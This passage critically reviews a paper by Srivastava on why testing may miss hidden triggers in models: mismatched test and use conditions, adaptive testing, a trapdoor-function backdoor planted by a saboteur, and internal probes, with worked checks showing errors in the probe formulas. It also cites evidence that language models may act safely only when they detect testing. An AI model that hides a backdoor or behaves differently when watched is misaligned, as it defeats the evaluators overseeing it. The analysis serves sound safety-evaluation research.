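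For example, snow might occur in one test out of 10,000 but on half the trips in a northern town. If a car always fails in snow and never otherwise, 1,000 tests miss the problem about 90% of the time. The expected error is at least 11 percentage points by the published bound and at least 23 by the doubled bound.

The large error comes from the difference between t and u. If the tests matched real use, u would equal t, and the published bound could never exceed about 0.09L/n, which is smaller than the 3/n that remains possible after n tests without a failure. The theorem therefore formalizes the problem of changed conditions. Srivastava also calculates how many random tests it takes to meet the trigger with 95% probability. For a trigger present in one test out of 1,000, the answer is 2,996, practically the same as the number of failure-free tests needed to certify a failure rate below 1 in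 1,000.

The second result concerns *adaptive* testing, in which the tester may choose any input and use earlier answers to pick the next one. The proof scatters the trigger over the inputs with a random function, so that every input has the same chance t of containing it. No strategy then finds it with probability above nt, and the bound is

(tL/4) × (1 − nt)

This bound depends on t rather than u. A trigger scattered at random is on average just as rare in use as in testing, so the unavoidable error is small. With t = 0.0001, L = 1 and 1,000 tests, it is about 0.00002. The theorem does not show that adaptive testing must miss a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use. For example, a tester in the northern town could choose to test in snow.

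The proof also assumes that real use is spread over far more inputs than the tester can try, although the theorem doesn't state this. If everyone sent the model the same request, the tester could send it too and learn exactly what happens.

Srivastava's third result does go beyond the elementary limit. It uses a *trapdoor one-way function*, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. The model misbehaves when the function turns one half of the input into the other half. Someone with the key can make every input in real use a trigger, while a tester without it has practically no chance of finding one, even with far more tests than the zero-failure number. The tester must also be unable to calculate the function in the easy direction, or they could construct a trigger themselves. The result therefore applies to deliberate sabotage by someone who controls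 both the model and its later inputs. It also relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case constructions and that ordinary trained models need not behave this way. But the paper cites emerging evidence that some language models can recognize when they are being tested and behave safely only then, in which case real use itself would trigger the unsafe behavior.

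### Inspecting a model's internals

Srivastava argues that testers can get past these limits by looking inside the model. In the paper's analysis, a *probe* reads the model's internal state and reports whether the trigger is active. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggered inputs it detects plus the share of ordinary inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. To estimate the average loss in use to within a tolerance d, with error probability α, the paper says that it is enough to have

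18 × ln(12/α)/(γ²d²)

samples from real use and the same number from testing.

The comparison with black-box testing is uneven because the black-box tester in the earlier theorems had no samples from real use. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, a tolerance of 0.01 and α = 0.05, the formula requires about 1.5 million samples of each kind. A tester with samples from real use could run the model on them and score the answers without a probe, and by Hoeffding's bound 18,445 samples would be enough.

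The proof also wrongly treats every test sample as informative about the loss under the trigger, although very few samples contain the trigger. Its formula for correcting the probe's mistakes is wrong as well. Suppose the trigger is present in 1% of inputs, the model always fails when it is present and never otherwise, and the probe is again right 90% of the time. The true failure rate is 1%, but the published formulas give about −0.8% even with unlimited data, so the stated number of samples does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

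A probe might still detect a trigger that ordinary tests miss, and the formula could be corrected to account for this. But to make the correction, the tester would need to know how often the probe detects an active trigger, and would need example inputs containing a trigger to measure that rate.
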